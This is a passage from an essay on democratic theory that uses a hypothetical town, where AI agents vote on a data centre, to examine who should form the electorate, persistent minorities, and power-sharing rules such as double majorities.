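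Estlund thinks a democratic procedure is legitimate if everyone with a qualified point of view could accept that it does better than chance at reaching good decisions, and that it is the best such procedure or close to it. This gives the defenders a reason to accept the finding about noise, at least if the agents aren't all copies, but much less reason to accept the decision to build. If the two sides share no standard for a good decision, they can't agree that the vote does better than chance, and the defenders' only remaining reason to accept the decision is Christiano's argument from equality.

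Both sides in the town could therefore agree beforehand on how to test the noise, for example by measuring it near a similar data centre, and then vote only on whether the benefits are worth the noise. This would prevent either group from presenting a preference as a prediction. The approach would fail if they couldn't agree on a test.

### Who decides who votes

All these arguments depend on who was entitled to vote, and the town can't settle this by voting. Suppose it holds a referendum on whether agents should keep the right to vote. The humans oppose it by 5,500 to 4,500, and all 2,000 agents support it. If only humans take part, the agents lose the right to vote. If everyone takes part, they keep it by 6,500 to 5,500. A second referendum on who should vote in the first would have the same problem.

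Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democracy can't determine who belongs to the voting group, because it presupposes that group. Arrhenius illustrates the difficulty with Northern Ireland in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. Two committed democrats could disagree about who should vote on its future. A unionist might want the whole United Kingdom to vote, or Northern Ireland alone, while an Irish nationalist might regard both boundaries as a kind of international gerrymander.

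Robert Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom a decision might affect, which pushes towards a world electorate. If the data centre would run a million new agents, they might have the largest stake in the vote, but they will exist only if the town builds it. Who is affected would then depend on the decision that those affected are supposed to help make.

*The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song, 2012) argues that the state should set the boundaries of the electorate. One practical reason for keeping roughly to existing states is that they already have institutions that hold power to account, and nobody has the authority to redraw them all. But a state's borders don't settle which of the minds inside them should vote. The agents in the town run on local servers and obey local laws, so the dispute over whether they should vote would remain.

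Arrhenius is less pessimistic than Whelan. He distinguishes democracy as a way of making decisions from democracy as an ideal, such as a fair distribution of power. People can't use the decision method to settle who votes in the first place, but they can still use the ideal to argue about who should. For example, they can see without holding a vote that a town which excluded women would distribute power unfairly.

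In practice, the existing human voters or their representatives will make the first decision about the agents' voting rights. Being there first doesn't make their decision fair, and as *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) points out, people who have the vote naturally resist extending it. One safeguard would be to let the agents argue their case in public and to review the decision at fixed intervals. The residents would also have a strong complaint if a company had changed the electorate without asking them.

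### Whether citizens are entitled to their present preferences

The park's defenders might say that the town belongs to the people who live there now, and that its decisions should match what they want. The humans-only result would then be a standard the town has to meet as well as a way of measuring change.

But every electorate changes. Suppose no agent ever gets the vote. Each year 200 of the town's 10,000 voters die or move away, and 200 new ones replace them, 60% of whom prefer the data centre. If the voters who leave have the same mix of views as everyone else, support for the park falls from 55% to 50% in about 20 years. After that, human votes alone could approve the data centre. The park's remaining supporters would be disappointed, but few people would say that the newcomers had wronged them.

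The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar argument in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He regards future AI systems as humanity's descendants. He argues that people now pass on more of what shapes behaviour through culture than through DNA, and that they are giving AI systems their own habits and ideals, including humour, friendship, law and democracy. He thinks favouring one's own generation over such descendants is a mistake that natural selection would work against.

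*Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* reconstructs Hanson's argument that fearing future AI systems more than future humans is just partiality towards one's own group. People have this extra fear because they expect AI systems to be more violent, or to have values that would make the future worthless, and Hanson thinks neither expectation is justified. Most of his opponents think at least one of them is. If AI values are likely to differ from ours far more than our grandchildren's will, the fear isn't arbitrary. Language models' answers to political questions have so far stayed mostly within the range of human opinion, which supports Hanson's view, but in the park vote, human and AI voters differ sharply.

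The appeal to natural selection is weak, because selection can favour something without making it right. Calling AI systems our descendants adds little, since one could also call a computer virus our child, as a reply to Hanson in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* notes. Hanson himself compares AI systems to people who might one day settle in space, and allows that once both groups exist, it might make sense for each to promote its own side. He objects to hostility before they exist. The agents in the town already exist, so even on his view the residents may vote for their park.

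The best argument for the residents is collective self-determination, the right of a community to organise itself according to its own values, even unwisely. Without a right like this, a neighbouring city could send 2,000 people to vote in the town for a day. But agents that have worked there for ten years might belong to the community, and would then share the right. The right also doesn't guarantee any particular result, because a community can change its mind. Revel and Pénigaud emphasise that people's preferences depend on the setting in which they are asked, so a week of public debate might have reduced the humans' 55% to 48%.

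Agents differ from ordinary newcomers in how quickly they can join the electorate. A child spends 18 years among the town's voters before becoming one, and the child and the voters influence each other. The town could copy this gradual entry by admitting at most 200 agents a year. If preferences stayed the same, there wouldn't be a majority for the data centre until the seventh year. The park's defenders would have time to persuade the agents or to protect the park by law. Hanson's picture of generational change also fits slow AI progress better. In 2023 he expected it to be decades before AI could replace people in most of their tasks, but by 2026 Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could describe agents with a degree of self-direction that would have seemed fanciful a few years earlier.

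The makers also chose the agents' values, at least in part, and with far more control than parents have over their children's. Hanson replies that stopping every team from creating descendants with unapproved values would take a frightening degree of global control, which he calls "value totalitarianism", though he admits such control deserves consideration. His objection is serious when applied to policing what people may build, but much weaker when applied to a town that refuses to give the vote to the agents people build.

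The residents therefore have a weak claim to particular results, but a much stronger claim that nobody should suddenly change the electorate to get a preferred result. The same objection would apply to a government that naturalised 2,000 people the week before a close vote.

### Groups that always lose

The park's defenders can accept losing it more easily if they can expect to win other votes. A persistent minority can't expect this, because the same majority outvotes it nearly every time. A voter with a 40% chance of losing each vote, independent of earlier results, has only about a one in 9,500 chance of losing ten in a row. If a whole group loses ten votes in a row on the questions it cares about most, bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

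On Christiano's account, a majority can undermine the authority of the vote even if it means well. Suppose the number of agents in the town grows to 12,000, and they usually vote together. They want to treat the residents well and spend generously on indoor exercise halls because these are efficient, but the residents keep asking for parks. If a group always loses on its fundamental interests, the town is publicly treating its members as inferiors, so the argument from equality no longer gives them a reason to obey. The human minority could rightly refuse simple majority rule and insist on a different arrangement.

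*Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) argues that majority rule seems equal only if one ignores the advantage of belonging to a larger group. A resident and an agent each have one vote, but the agent also has thousands of allies who want what it wants. Unequal formal rules, such as federalism, can sometimes bring residents and agents closer to real equality.

The same reasoning applies to an artificial minority. If there are 10,000 humans and 2,000 agents, the humans can win every vote on when owners may delete an agent. Bradley and Saad think it wrongs Emma to give her no say in rules that shape her life. Giving her a vote that always loses would be only a slight improvement, and she could reject majority rule for the same reason as the residents.

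This complaint is convincing only if the losing group has important interests of its own and the majority keeps sacrificing them. Repeated losses alone are not enough. People who want to enslave their neighbours should lose every time, and a company could design a few hundred agents with strange demands and present them as an oppressed minority.

### Ways to share power

A constitution can prevent any majority from removing certain protections. It might protect residents' homes, drinking water and right to vote, and forbid deleting agents without a hearing. *Defining the demos* (2012) suggests asking what a group may permissibly do before asking who should belong to it. Who votes on the river matters less if nobody may poison it. But a park is hardly a basic right, and the town would have nothing left to decide if it protected everything that somebody valued.

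A double majority gives more protection by requiring most of the humans and most of the agents to support a change. This can be a demanding test. Arrhenius cites estimates that 96% of Catholics but only 52% of Protestants in Northern Ireland supported the Good Friday Agreement in the 1998 referendum. Had the referendum required a majority in each community, which it didn't, a drop of about two points among Protestants would have defeated the agreement. For some decisions, the Northern Ireland Assembly now accepts either a majority in both main communities or a softer test of 60% overall and at least 40% in each.

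The table applies these rules to the town's 10,000 humans and 2,000 agents. The two proposals about deletion start from opposite laws.

| Proposal | Humans in favour | Agents in favour | All voters in favour | Simple majority | Double majority | 60% overall, 40% in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre in the park | 45% | 90% | 52.5% | passes | fails | fails |
| Legalise deleting idle agents | 65% | 0% | 54.2% | passes | fails | fails |
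| Ban deleting idle agents | 42% | 100% | 51.7% | passes | fails | fails |
| New reservoir | 66% | 40% | 61.7% | passes | fails | passes |

The double majority saves the park for the residents and stops them from legalising deletion against the agents' wishes. But like a supermajority rule, it protects existing laws, nearly all of which humans wrote before the agents arrived. If deletion is already legal, the agents cannot ban it on their own. The double majority also violates two of May's conditions, because it favours the status quo and because swapping a human's ballot with an agent's can change the result.

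Requiring approval from both humans and agents can block many proposals. If 1,000 agents oppose a proposal, it fails even if the other 11,000 voters support it. Suppose humans and agents each approve 60 of 100 proposals. If the two groups' opinions are unrelated, about 36 proposals will pass. The number could be anywhere from 20 to 60, depending on how many of the same proposals both groups approve.

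One advantage is that copying agents no longer helps them outvote people, since two million agents have the same veto as 2,000. But a company that added 2,001 copies of its own agent would outnumber the other 2,000 and control the veto. Officials would also need to know which voters are human, and *Toward Web 4.0* notes that no current blockchain standard guarantees this for online voting.

Separate chambers work much like a double majority, except that elected members can bargain. The agents' chamber might drop the park site in return for cheaper power elsewhere, a trade voters can't make on a yes-or-no ballot. But separate chambers also entrench the division between the groups. The 4,500 residents who wanted the data centre and the 200 agents who wanted the park would each be grouped with their opponents on this question, and politicians in both chambers would gain by treating every issue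 as humans against machines.

In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky defends only a few limits on majorities, those that protect basic rights or stop a temporary majority from destroying its rivals. Special protections for powerful minorities may once have helped countries become democratic, but he thinks the healthiest democracies today give majorities more power. His warning about such protections applies to the agents' veto if a few rich companies back it. It applies less to 10,000 people outnumbered by a million agents, because simple majority rule could leave them with no influence.

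Dividing jurisdictions avoids some of these vetoes. The residents could decide about parks, schools and streets, and the agents about the rules inside their own data centres. Each group would have a majority in its own jurisdiction. Where one group's decisions harmed the other, they could negotiate, as Canada can negotiate with the United States over acid rain without Canadians voting in American elections. For example, the agents might pay for a data centre site outside the town and compensate the nearest households for the noise. The two groups would still share a river and an electricity supply, so they would need joint rules for both, and someone would have to decide which questions count as joint.
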